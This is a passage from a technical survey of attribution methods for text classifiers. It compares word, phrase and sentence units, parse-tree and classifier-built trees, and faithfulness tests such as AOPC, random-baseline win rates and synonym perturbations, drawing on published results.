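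*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It masks words at random, fits decision trees that predict the classifier's output from the remaining words, and extracts the interactions from those decision trees. On IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which calculates the Shapley interaction index exactly from such decision trees. ProxySHAP can then correct for the difference between the decision trees and the real classifier. The correction helps with fewer than about 30 words or a very large number of runs, but otherwise it can add more error than it removes. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 text, image and tabular datasets.

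Butler and colleagues also took the groups of words with the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and left out one word at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest, so strong interactions tend to nest, as phrases in a tree do. But they need not fit into a single tree, because groups can partly overlap. A classifier might combine "never" with "fails" and "fails" with "impress", and a tree can keep only one of these pairs together at the lowest level.

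A list of 200 interactions is too long for most readers. It is better suited to checking a tree, by searching for strong interactions between words that the tree joins only near the top.

### When the parser and the classifier disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with those of the Berkeley parser for networks trained on two tasks, classifying sentiment (SST-2) and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the parser.

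| Source of the tree | Sentiment | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 17.67 | 36.06 |
| ELMo, an earlier language model | 16.72 | 15.38 |
| CNN | 11.69 | 15.19 |
| LSTM | 29.06 | 12.65 |
| Transformer | 23.49 | 3.45 |
| Random trees | 16.32 | 15.12 |
| Splitting off the first word each time | 47.35 | 60.46 |

BERT's sentiment trees agree with the parser's trees hardly more than random trees do, and every network's trees agree less than those built by a rule that ignores the words. Zhang and Nie found much the same with ACD. On a different measure of overlap with a parser's trees, trees from two sentiment LSTMs scored 29.7 and 30.2, while random trees scored 27.6.

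These low scores don't establish that sentiment classifiers ignore grammar. They count every node equally, including those in neutral stretches, where all the interactions are close to zero and small errors in the estimates decide which words join. A classifier that only adds up word weights has no interactions at all, so any tree describes it equally well, and its agreement with a parser would be due to chance. A stricter comparison would count only the nodes with strong interactions. The parser also makes mistakes on reviews, but far too few to explain such low scores.

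BERT's result for grammatical acceptability is more informative, because the same method, applied to the same kind of network, found trees twice as close to the parser's when the task depended on grammar. This suggests that the trees at least partly reflect the task, and that judging sentiment depends less on combining words into constituents. Zhang and Nie raise the same possibility, but also suggest that the networks may have learned accidental patterns in the data.

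Zhang and Nie also trained new networks to combine words in the order given by the LSTMs' trees. The best of these classified 63.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 78.1% for a network that used the parser's trees. The two kinds of network also learned from different phrase labels, so the gap is not due to tree shape alone. The result is still a reason to doubt that combining words in the order of the extracted trees is a good way to work out sentiment, but the trees could faithfully explain a classifier even if it isn't.

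When the parser's tree and the classifier's tree disagree on a single review, the parser may have made a mistake, the classifier may combine words across a grammatical boundary, or the interactions may be too weak to determine a tree. Printing the interaction broken at each cut helps distinguish these causes. In the wrong tree discussed earlier, which joins "bad" to "overall", the parser's first cut breaks an interaction of 7, although another cut would have broken only 1. A gap that large is a reason to check the sentence, whereas a gap between 0.2 and 0.1 would be too small to mean anything.

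A tree built from the classifier also has drawbacks for the reader. Fragments such as "waste of good" are harder to judge than complete phrases, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank has human ratings only for the nodes of its own parse trees. Groups of non-adjacent words are also hard to display. Ju and colleagues show only the newly formed group on each row, first "good" with "lively" and then both with "Entertains", so the reader has to find the words in the sentence again. Two classifiers will usually produce different trees for the same review, so their scores can be compared on only a few phrases. Choosing the strongest of many estimated interactions also tends to select those exaggerated by chance. A parse tree avoids this problem because it is fixed before anyone runs the classifier.

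For most purposes, it is therefore better to display the parse tree and use the classifier's interactions to check it. HEDGE's first cut of a 20-word sentence takes about 40 classifier runs, roughly as many as scoring each node of a binary parse tree on its own. If the cut falls at a boundary that is also in the parse tree, the two agree on the main division. If not, the report can show the phrase that the parser split, with its own score, beside the tree.

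## How the size of the units changes what the model appears to rely on

The table collects the scores of "bad" and "not bad" in "Not bad overall" from the methods described so far.

| Method | "bad" | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase run alone | −3.00 | +2.00 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | −2.00 | +2.00 |
| LS-Tree | −0.63 | +0.75 |
| Owen value | +0.25 | +2.50 |
| Shapley value, word scores summed | +0.33 | +2.67 |
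| Shapley value, phrase as one player | +0.33 | +2.50 |
| Removal from the full text | +4.00 | +3.00 |

Every row except Sampling and Occlusion, which uses invented rewrites, comes from the same eight coalition values. The word "bad" is therefore negative in three rows and positive in four because the rows make different comparisons, not because of the classifier. The columns also make different comparisons. A score can change between the word and the phrase because the phrase includes interactions between its words, because the score averages over different contexts, or because the classifier receives different altered texts.

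### Interactions inside the unit

When "not bad" is a single player, its Shapley value is 2.17 higher than the value of "bad" as a separate player. The phrase gains 3 from the half of the interaction between "not" and "bad" that had gone to "not", loses 1 because "not" has a value of −1 on its own, and gains 0.17 from a larger share of the three-word interaction.

The phrase score doesn't depend on splitting the interaction equally between the words, because both halves go to the same unit. But it also doesn't show how the words within the phrase interact. The purely additive classifier described at the start has the same three word scores and gives "not bad" 2.67 instead of 2.50. The word and phrase scores of the two classifiers therefore differ only by this 0.17, even though one classifier reverses "bad" and the other doesn't.

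Scoring larger units can also reveal evidence that scoring single words misses. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), removing one of two redundant cues lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, because of saturation. If both cues are in the same sentence, removing the sentence shows their joint effect.

### Different contexts and different fragments

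The word "overall" isolates the effect of context because it is the same unit at both levels. Its score rises from 0.33 to 0.50 when "not" and "bad" become one player, even though the classifier responds to "overall" in the same way. "Overall" adds 1 after "not bad" and nothing in any other context. The "not bad" context gets a third of the weight in the average when the three words are separate players, and half when "not bad" is a single player.

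The word-level calculation also needs the classifier's output for "not overall" and "bad overall", which the phrase-level calculation never uses. Suppose the classifier gave "bad overall", a fragment people are unlikely to write on its own, an odd value of −1 instead of −3. The word scores would become 1.67 for "not", 0.67 for "bad" (double its original score) and 0.67 for "overall", while the phrase scores would stay at 2.50 and 0.50.

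Recomputing the scores with a second removal method helps to separate these two causes. The context weights stay the same, but the model's odd outputs on fragments usually change. If the word scores change a lot and the phrase scores hardly change, the fragments are the likely cause.

| Observation | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| "Bad" alone is −3 and "not bad" alone is +2 | The classifier, for a given removal method |
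| "Not" and "bad" have an interaction of 6 | The classifier, for a given removal method |
| "Bad" scores +0.33 and not −3 | The rule for dividing interactions |
| "Overall" rises from 0.33 to 0.50 | The weights of the contexts |
| Word scores change with the removal method but phrase scores don't | The classifier's reaction to fragments |

"The model relies on 'bad'" and "the model relies on 'not bad'" can therefore both describe the same behaviour. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for text generators have no fixed meaning until one states the model score, what stays fixed, the output, the generation process and the features that can receive credit. In one of his experiments, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know which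 part of the question mattered. Nguyen treats classifiers as the simpler case, where attribution is well defined, but the running example suggests that one also needs to state the units for a classifier's scores.

### Sentences compared with words

Most of the evidence on unit size compares words with sentences. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues argue for using sentences because removing them leaves more natural text and there are far fewer combinations to try.

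They tested the first claim on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, removing either a random sentence or an equal number of words chosen at random. BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which many classifiers take as input. The researchers measured how far, on average, the embeddings of the altered texts would have to move to match the distribution of the originals. The distance was 8.6 for missing words and 4.1 for missing sentences. Their program for recognising altered texts used the same kind of embeddings. With BERT and Amazon reviews, it was right 81% of the time when five words were missing and 59% when a sentence was missing, compared with 50% for guessing. With RoBERTa the figures were 87% and 76%, so the program could still often detect a missing sentence.

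These experiments remove only one sentence from each text. Shapley values for sentences also require texts with most sentences missing, which may look much less natural. A shift in the embeddings shows that the input is unusual, but not how much the classifier's output worsens.

The passages average 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences, which gives about 3 × 10^41 combinations of words but only 34 of sentences. Twenty runs of the classifier cover more than half of the sentence combinations.

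To test whether this improves explanations, Rychener and colleagues used QUACKIE, a benchmark in which a model decides whether a passage answers a question. The correct explanation is by definition the sentence that contains the answer. The table shows how well each method's top sentence matched the correct one, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Altered texts | Classification model | Question-answering model |
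|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences as units | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME, word scores summed | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, word scores summed | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Gradients, word scores summed | none | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Random scores | none | 24.6 | 25.4 |

Scoring sentences with 10 altered texts worked far better than LIME with 100, but the size of the units doesn't explain the whole gap. The benchmark requires a sentence as the answer, which favours methods that score sentences directly. LIME also estimated about 138 word scores from 100 texts, while the sentence method estimated about five scores from 10. More texts would help LIME, though even with 1,000 it did worse than the sentence method on a random subset of passages. The sentence method also removes as few sentences as possible, whereas LIME removes about half of the words.

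The gradient row supports this reading. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's internal representation, so they require no altered texts. These word scores, summed over each sentence, matched the sentence method on one model and did worse on the other. Word scores can therefore identify the right sentence, and much of LIME's poor performance seems to come from estimating them with too few, badly damaged texts.

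QUACKIE does not test sentiment. The answer to a question is often in one sentence, but a reviewer may express the same opinion in every paragraph. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain when no single sentence determines the label.

Rychener and colleagues also show two explanations of a negative film review. LIME highlights only the word "worst", which is quicker to read. The sentence method highlights the whole sentence, which shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain and not the worst screenplay. But the classifier in this example is a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that uses weighted word counts. Unless its features include word pairs, it cannot directly detect that "worst" describes the villain. The longer highlight helps the reader understand the review, but it may also suggest that the classifier used this connection.

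### Are sentence scores more stable?

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares scores for sentences and tokens on three datasets and four models, including BERT. Its IMDb film reviews average 232 words and ten sentences. For each text, it estimates Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, using 2,048 coalitions plus two per unit.

They first repeated the calculation ten times on the same text and model, and compared which units were in the top quarter each time. With BERT on IMDb, the median overlap between runs was 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. This is as expected, because ten sentences form only 1,024 coalitions, fewer than the number sampled, so there should be little sampling error. On the study's Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, the gap with BERT fell to 12 points.

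Zafar and colleagues also computed sentence scores by adding up token scores. The stability advantage of sentences on IMDb then disappeared, with overlaps 0 to 5 points lower than for tokens. The stability comes from calculating scores with few players, so calculating token scores and then grouping them by sentence doesn't provide it.

A second test compared two copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and agreed on 98% of IMDb predictions. The copies had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens. Two or three sentences are easier to match exactly than dozens of tokens, but chance doesn't explain the result, since two random pairs from ten sentences would match only 2% of the time. On the Wikipedia articles, though, agreement was higher for tokens than for sentences with all four models.

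More agreement between the copies is not necessarily better. Two networks can predict the same labels using different words. Accurate word scores would then differ, while sentence scores might agree only because the same sentences contain both sets of words. That agreement would not show which words each network uses.

The third test compared a trained model with one whose upper layers had random weights. A good method should give different explanations for the two. With BERT on IMDb, the top sentences for the two models had no overlap in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for the top tokens. This is weak evidence in favor of sentences, because two random choices of two sentences out of ten have no overlap 62% of the time, and two random choices of three sentences out of ten have none 29% of the time. With dozens of tokens, some overlap is almost certain by chance.

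### Which units help people, and which change the prediction?

Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label IMDb reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 87% without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. The difference between the two kinds of highlight was not significant at the study's corrected threshold of 0.017 (p = 0.03). On the harder task of recognising promotional Wikipedia articles, accuracy was highest with highlighted sentences, at 65% compared with 62% without highlights, but the differences between the three conditions were not significant. Participants judged the texts, not the classifier's behaviour, so the study measures how highlights affect reading.

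Tokens did much better than sentences when Zafar and colleagues tested the model by deleting the highest-scoring units in order until BERT's prediction changed. On IMDb, this took 15% of the text with tokens and 61% with sentences. Measuring the amount of deleted text favors small units, because opinion words are often spread over a whole review and deleting a sentence also deletes its neutral words. QUACKIE, similarly, favors sentences.

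In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tried to make such comparisons fairer by giving every type of explanation the same number of tokens. They compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans across 12 combinations of two tasks (fact-checking and deciding whether one sentence follows from another), two models and three ways of computing scores.

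| Test | Best result |
|---|---|
| Removing the top tokens changes the prediction | Single tokens in 7 of 12, token pairs in 5 |
| The top tokens are enough to keep the prediction | Span pairs in 7 of 12, single tokens in 3 |
| The explanation helps a second model to imitate the first | Span pairs in 9 of 12 |
| The explanation matches human annotations | Both kinds of pairs ahead of single tokens |

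Sun and colleagues suggest that spans keep more of the meaning but include tokens that don't contribute to the prediction. This would explain why spans are better at preserving a prediction than at changing it. In sentiment analysis, keeping "not bad" together may similarly preserve a positive label, while the extra words in a long phrase use up the token allowance.

The comparison is less informative about phrase scores on a parse tree. Each pair links two separate texts, such as a claim and its evidence, and the method forms spans by clustering token interactions and averaging their scores. It never scores a span by removing it as a unit. Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the comparison, so it adds no new test of sentiment classifiers.

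*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the units themselves. In its main example, a language model decides whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. The user began with sentences, then isolated phrases such as "signature and only dish". A fidelity score based on removing and restoring words rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Some of this rise is expected, because with smaller units the relevant words can be removed without the neutral words around them. The user also chose the new units after seeing the first scores, so the second result isn't an independent test.

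In a separate study, four machine-learning experts compared explanations made by CafGa users with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They preferred the users' explanations in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. For Yelp sentiment, the shares were 67%, 33% and 0%. People evidently like units that make sense to them, but with only four judges, the exact percentages mean little.

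### Starting with sentences and refining

A long review doesn't need the same level of detail throughout. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduced MExGen, which scores large units first and divides only some of them:

1. Split the text into sentences and score each one.
2. Select a few sentences, usually those with the highest scores.
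3. Split these into phrases or words. For phrases, MExGen cuts a dependency tree into pieces up to a maximum length, then rejoins some of the short ones.
4. Score the mixture of whole sentences and smaller units.

To save computation, it uses scoring methods that scale linearly with the number of units. One is a local Shapley value that varies only the neighbouring units, and another is a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time.

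The tests covered summaries and question answering. The researchers removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring units, and measured the average change in the output. On BBC news, MExGen's LIME version reached 14.7 and PartitionSHAP 10.7 for one summarisation model, and 21.3 and 20.0 for a larger one. When MExGen instead scored units by removing them one at a time from the full text, it reached only 18.4 with the larger model, below PartitionSHAP, so sensible units don't make up for a weak scoring method. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference between sentence-level and mixed explanations.

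Boyle and colleagues object that the selection in step 2 may never examine a relevant phrase in a sentence with a low score. This is a serious risk in sentiment analysis. If the praise in "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess" scores +3 and the criticism scores −3, the sentence scores about zero and the method doesn't split it, although it contains two of the strongest opinions in the review. Running the model on each clause alone would reveal both opinions and take two extra runs.

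Dividing one unit can also change the scores of the others. Dividing "not bad" into words lowers the Shapley value of "overall" from 0.50 back to 0.33, and a reader who sees both versions may think that "overall" has become less important. Owen values avoid this change.

### Choosing a level

Software often sets the unit size by default. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining language models, offers tokens, words and sentences, and defaults to words because pieces of words are hard to interpret. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) recommends tokens for very short texts, grammatical constituents for medium ones and sentences for long ones. Rychener and colleagues similarly suggest words for tweets, and paragraphs for very long texts whose sentences depend on each other.

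Text length is a reasonable starting point for choosing the unit size because it determines how much computation is needed, but splitting a text into sentences can still leave many combinations to test. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, using at most 1,000 altered texts. Fifteen sentences have 32,768 combinations, so 1,000 texts cover about 3% of them.

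The right unit also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Checking whether a classifier reacts to a particular name requires word scores, while finding which complaint made a review negative requires scores for clauses or sentences. Delaunay used word scores to compare models that split text into different tokens, since a score for a token that exists in only one model has no counterpart in the others.

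Within a sentence, the classifier's behaviour can help determine which level of the parse tree to report. A practical rule is to report the smallest phrase whose effect has the same sign when the phrase is run alone and when it is removed from the full text. "Bad" and "not" both fail this test, but "not bad" passes. In the sarcastic review "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the clause "if you have no taste" also fails, so it should be reported only as part of the whole sentence. The rule needs about two runs per node, or fewer than 80 for a 20-word sentence with a binary tree. It tests each phrase only with all or none of the surrounding text, so a phrase that passes may still change sign when only some of that text is present.

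For a complete review, these steps combine the rule with the coarse-to-fine approach:

1. Decide on the output, the removal method and the units before looking at any scores.
2. Score the sentences, using exact Shapley values if there are no more than about ten.
3. Divide the sentences with the largest positive and negative scores, and also any near zero whose clauses have strong opposite scores when run alone.
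4. Inside these sentences, move up the parse tree from each word until the two signs agree.
5. If sampling was necessary, repeat it and drop distinctions that change from run to run.

### Reporting a change of sign

A phrase can have the opposite sign from one of its words even when the classifier hasn't reversed that word's effect. Suppose that in "dull but brilliant", "dull" is worth −1, "but" is worth 0 and "brilliant" is worth +3. If the classifier adds these values, the phrase scores +2. The phrase is positive because "brilliant" outweighs "dull", with no interaction between the words.

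The sum of the parts distinguishes the two cases:

| Phrase | Sum of its words run alone | Phrase run alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull but brilliant | −1 + 0 + 3 = +2 | +2 | One word outweighs another |
| not bad | −1 − 3 = −4 | +2 | The combination reverses the sign |

When a phrase's score and the sum of its parts' scores have opposite signs, the interaction between the parts is responsible. All the scores compared must use the same output scale, preferably log-odds, and the same removal method. They should not be Shapley values. In the opening table, the Shapley values are positive for both "bad" and "not bad", so they do not show that the classifier reverses the effect of "bad".

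The four runs, for "not", "bad", "not bad" and the empty text, are also worth repeating with another removal method. If the reversal disappears, the report should describe it as a reaction to one kind of altered text. If it remains, a caption can state it without mentioning reliance: "Kept alone, 'bad' lowers the log-odds of a positive label by 3 and 'not bad' raises them by 2. The effect of the two words together is 6 higher than the sum of their separate effects. The reversal appears with both removal methods."

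## Testing whether the scores describe the classifier

A score can be wrong even when the output, removal method and units were chosen carefully. Sampling error may have distorted it, or the method may rely on a false assumption about the classifier. The tests below start with those that take the least work, because scores that fail an early test aren't worth testing further. Most of the published results come from LSTM and BERT classifiers and date from 2019 to 2023. Their rankings of methods are now mainly of historical interest, but the results still show what each test measures and misses.

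### Repeating the calculation

Methods that sample coalitions give different scores on each run unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured these differences for a BERT classifier on 500 Yelp reviews. They ran each method with five seeds and compared the token rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

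| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| 25 random orders of arrival | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

Studies typically use 25, 200 or 2,000 coalitions. With 200, two runs share only about one of their five highest-scoring tokens. The rank correlation somewhat exaggerates the disagreement between runs, because a long review contains many neutral tokens whose order hardly matters, but those tokens don't explain the small overlap in the top five.

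The method in the last row averages over random orders of arrival, like the six-order calculation for "Not bad overall". Each order takes about one run of the classifier per token, so for reviews of fewer than 320 tokens, 25 orders need fewer runs than 8,000 coalitions. The 25 orders still took longer here because the method works through each order step by step.

The average squared difference between two runs' scores is a poor substitute for comparing their rankings. With 25 coalitions, it was close to zero even though the rankings had almost nothing in common. When a review has more tokens than the regression has samples, the scores are probably all small, so they differ little between runs even if their order is nearly random.

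Yang and colleagues found that stability declined as texts got longer and was already much lower at 20 tokens. This check is therefore most important for GrammarSHAP at the bottom of the tree, where there are the most players.

Stable scores can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT model to predict the scores directly from the text. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds and always gives the same scores for the same text. Its scores did better than Kernel SHAP with 200 coalitions but worse than the slower methods in a deletion test in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026).

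### Deleting the highest-scoring words

If the highest-scoring words support the prediction, deleting them should lower its probability. The most common measure of this is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC(k) = (1/N) × Σ [ p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top k% of words) ]

where the sum runs over N texts and ŷ is the label that the classifier gives the full text x. Higher is better. Despite the name, published figures often use a single value of k, such as 20%. A companion measure, the log-odds score, replaces the words with padding and averages ln(p after / p before), so lower is better. Its name is misleading, because it compares probabilities and not odds. Removing "not" from "Not bad overall" lowers the log-odds by 6, from +3 to −3, but the log-odds score is only −3.

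If the empty text again has a probability of 0.50, deleting one word from the running example has these effects:

| Word deleted | Text left | Probability of "positive" | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | bad overall | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| bad | not overall | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| overall | not bad | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Shapley, Owen and Banzhaf values, LS-Tree, SyntaxShap and leave-one-out all rank "not" first, so all six get a drop of 0.91. The test can't distinguish them, even though their scores for "bad" range from −3 to +4, because it uses only the identity of the top word. Running the classifier on each word alone gives "overall" the highest score and therefore a drop of just 0.07, although those scores accurately measure how the classifier responds to isolated words. AOPC tests only whether removing these words from this text lowers the output, so a poor result doesn't mean that scores that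 measure something else are wrong.

Chen and colleagues used AOPC to compare HEDGE, their method for building a tree from the classifier, with earlier methods. Ju and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own method, which can group words that aren't adjacent. Both groups tested BERT on SST-2 and deleted 20% of the words.

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
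| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.420 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.497 |
| L-Shapley, restricted to neighbouring words | 0.435 | 0.456 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.411 | not tested |
| Random orders of arrival | 0.462 | not tested |
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Non-adjacent groups | not tested | 0.537 |

LIME came last in the first study but ahead of HEDGE in the second. Its scores in the two studies differ by 36 points on nominally the same test, so implementation details must matter a great deal. That difference is far larger than HEDGE's 1.5-point lead over leave-one-out in the first study.

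The test also favours methods that use the same kind of deletion. If it deletes only one word, no method can beat leave-one-out, which ranks first the word whose removal lowers the output most. Chen and colleagues found that leave-one-out beat even HEDGE when they deleted few words, and suspected this was why. Changing how words are removed can also change which method scores better. In Ju and colleagues' results, leave-one-out beats L-Shapley by 2.3 points with padding but loses by 3.6 with deletion.

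AOPC also leaves out words that count against the label, such as criticism in a positive review, which many readers want to know about. To test these words, one can delete the phrase with the most negative score and check whether the label's probability rises. If it doesn't, the score may still be correct, because a score that averages over contexts can disagree with a single deletion, as the Owen value of "if you have no taste" does in the sarcastic review.

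### Testing phrases

HEDGE's AOPC figures don't test its tree. Chen and colleagues ranked only the single words at the bottom of the tree, and HEDGE scores each word by running the classifier on that word alone, so a random tree would have given the same 0.479.

Ju and colleagues did use groups of words. They divided each group's score equally among its words, deleted the highest-scoring groups first and kept the total number of deleted words the same for every method. A method with many groups has more candidates to choose from, which might be an advantage in itself, so they also tried merging words at random. Random merging was slightly better than using single words at some deletion levels on SST-2, but it didn't help on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Merging adjacent groups by interaction was clearly better than merging at random, and allowing non-adjacent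 groups was better still.

This is better evidence that the groups contain information about the classifier. It doesn't show that the rest of the tree is right, because the test uses only the groups selected for deletion. Dividing a group's score equally among its words also discards any differences between them, including opposite signs.

Chen and colleagues' cohesion score tests whether the words in a phrase affect the prediction together. To compute it, they remove the highest-scoring phrase from a sentence, put its words back one at a time at random positions, and measure how much the probability of the predicted label falls. They average this fall over 100 shuffles per sentence.

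| Method and classifier | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| HEDGE, CNN | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |

BERT's higher scores suggest that it depends more on word order. The evidence comparing the methods is weaker. HEDGE leads by half a percentage point with the LSTM on SST-2, and the methods may have selected phrases of different lengths. Shuffling a long phrase disrupts more of the sentence, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both methods can select very long ones. They limited phrases to five words in their human study but mention no limit for this test. A fairer test would also shuffle random phrases of the same length.

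Cohesion detects only interactions that depend on word order. Moving "superb" and "masterful" may not change the output, however strongly they interact. A more direct test of additive scores is to measure the gap between predicted and actual outputs, discussed earlier, on coalitions left out of the calculation.

### Comparing with random words

Deleting a fifth of a sentence often lowers the probability of its label, no matter which words are deleted. A good raw score may therefore show only that the classifier handles damaged text badly. ICE, the 2026 framework by Basu and Chakraborty, tests for this by comparing the explanation with random choices. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, removes the rest and measures how much of the original output remains. It then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that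 it beats. In the film review quoted earlier, "gorgeous" and "seductive" have a win rate of 92% when the other tokens are deleted and 68% when they are replaced with tokens from other texts.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. With deletion, the explanation did worse than random tokens (a win rate below 50%) in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method. About half of those 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which may be too close to chance to count as worse. On SST-2, the win rate was below 50% for gradient scores on five of the seven models and for attention scores on one.

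Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate of 55% as the threshold for positive evidence. In 5 of 28 comparisons, whether the win rate met that threshold depended on whether text was deleted or replaced with mask tokens. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but on IMDb reviews most models had higher ones with masks. One Llama model's rate there rose from 71% with deletion to 92% with masks. Masks were unsuitable for GPT-2, whose attention scores on SST-2 had a win rate of 60% with deletion and 13% with masks.

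For BERT on SST-2, the study reports how many sentences had an explanation significantly better than random. LIME achieved this in 11.4% of 500 sentences, and three other methods in none. The zeros are weaker evidence against those methods than they seem, because a method that was significantly better in 40 sentences would also score zero. With 100 random sets per sentence, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, so after the standard correction for testing 500 sentences, the number of significant results must be either zero or at least 50.

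A companion experiment, which removed steps from the written reasoning of large language models instead of tokens from their input, shows that raw scores can be misleading. On sentiment classification with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the selected steps had a high raw removal score of 0.86, but they scored higher than only 20% of random choices.

Basu and Chakraborty did not test Shapley values or phrase scores. When phrase scores are tested against random choices, those choices should be stretches of adjacent words, because scattered words leave a different kind of damaged text. Sun and colleagues compared single tokens, token pairs, span pairs and random tokens. All the single-token and span methods beat random tokens at changing the prediction, but on fact-checking, token pairs and span pairs both struggled to beat random tokens at preserving it.

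### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so the result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A method that gives every word a high score therefore keeps more text and looks better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* demonstrates this with a Llama model on IMDb. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient-based scores kept about 20, and the random scores better preserved the model's output.

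The proposed correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ s(i)^α = π

where m is the number of words. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, lowers the expected share of words kept from 50% to 34% without changing their order. The test then compares all methods at the same π and averages over values from 0.05 to 0.95. With this correction, random scores came last of nine methods on IMDb at preserving Llama's output.

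On SST-2, the version that removes high-scoring words still didn't separate explanations from random scores, which ranked second of nine with Llama and first with Mistral. One possible reason is that the test counts any change in the model's next-word probabilities, including changes unrelated to sentiment. Most methods also beat random scores only when the target was above one half, where the test keeps or removes most of the text. The results therefore offer little support for trusting the few highlighted words a reader usually looks at.

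The correction needs scores between 0 and 1, so signed phrase scores would have to be tested as two separate sets, one for positive phrases and one for negative phrases.

### Changing a word or two

Replacing a word with a near-synonym should usually leave the explanation mostly unchanged. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on 500 sentences from SST-2 in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. They replaced words with close neighbours that had the same part of speech, kept only the altered sentences whose label stayed the same, and compared the word rankings before and after. The table shows rank correlations when fewer than 10% of the words changed, which means one word in a 20-word sentence. "Worst case" refers to the replacements that changed the scores most.

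| Classifier and method | Worst case | Random replacements |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, LIME | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, LIME | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.81 |

LIME samples altered texts at random, so its ranking varies somewhat between runs on the same sentence. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, involves no sampling. Its correlations are about the same as LIME's, so sampling is unlikely to be the main cause.

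The scores may have changed because the classifier responded differently. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT still labels it negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57, and a faithful explanation should reflect this large drop. The new sentence is also ungrammatical. The RoBERTa results are stronger evidence that the explanations are fragile, because the model's average confidence stayed at 0.98 even after four replacements. But Sinha and colleagues can't rule out that RoBERTa used different words to reach the same confidence.

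For phrase scores, a replacement can also change the parse tree. Repeating the test with the original tree shows how much of the difference comes from the parser.

### Agreement with human ratings

The human phrase ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank record how people judge each phrase, which may differ from how a classifier treats it. Jin and colleagues computed the correlation between these ratings and the phrase scores from several methods, using classifiers they had not trained on the phrase ratings.

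| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Sampling and Contextual Decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 |
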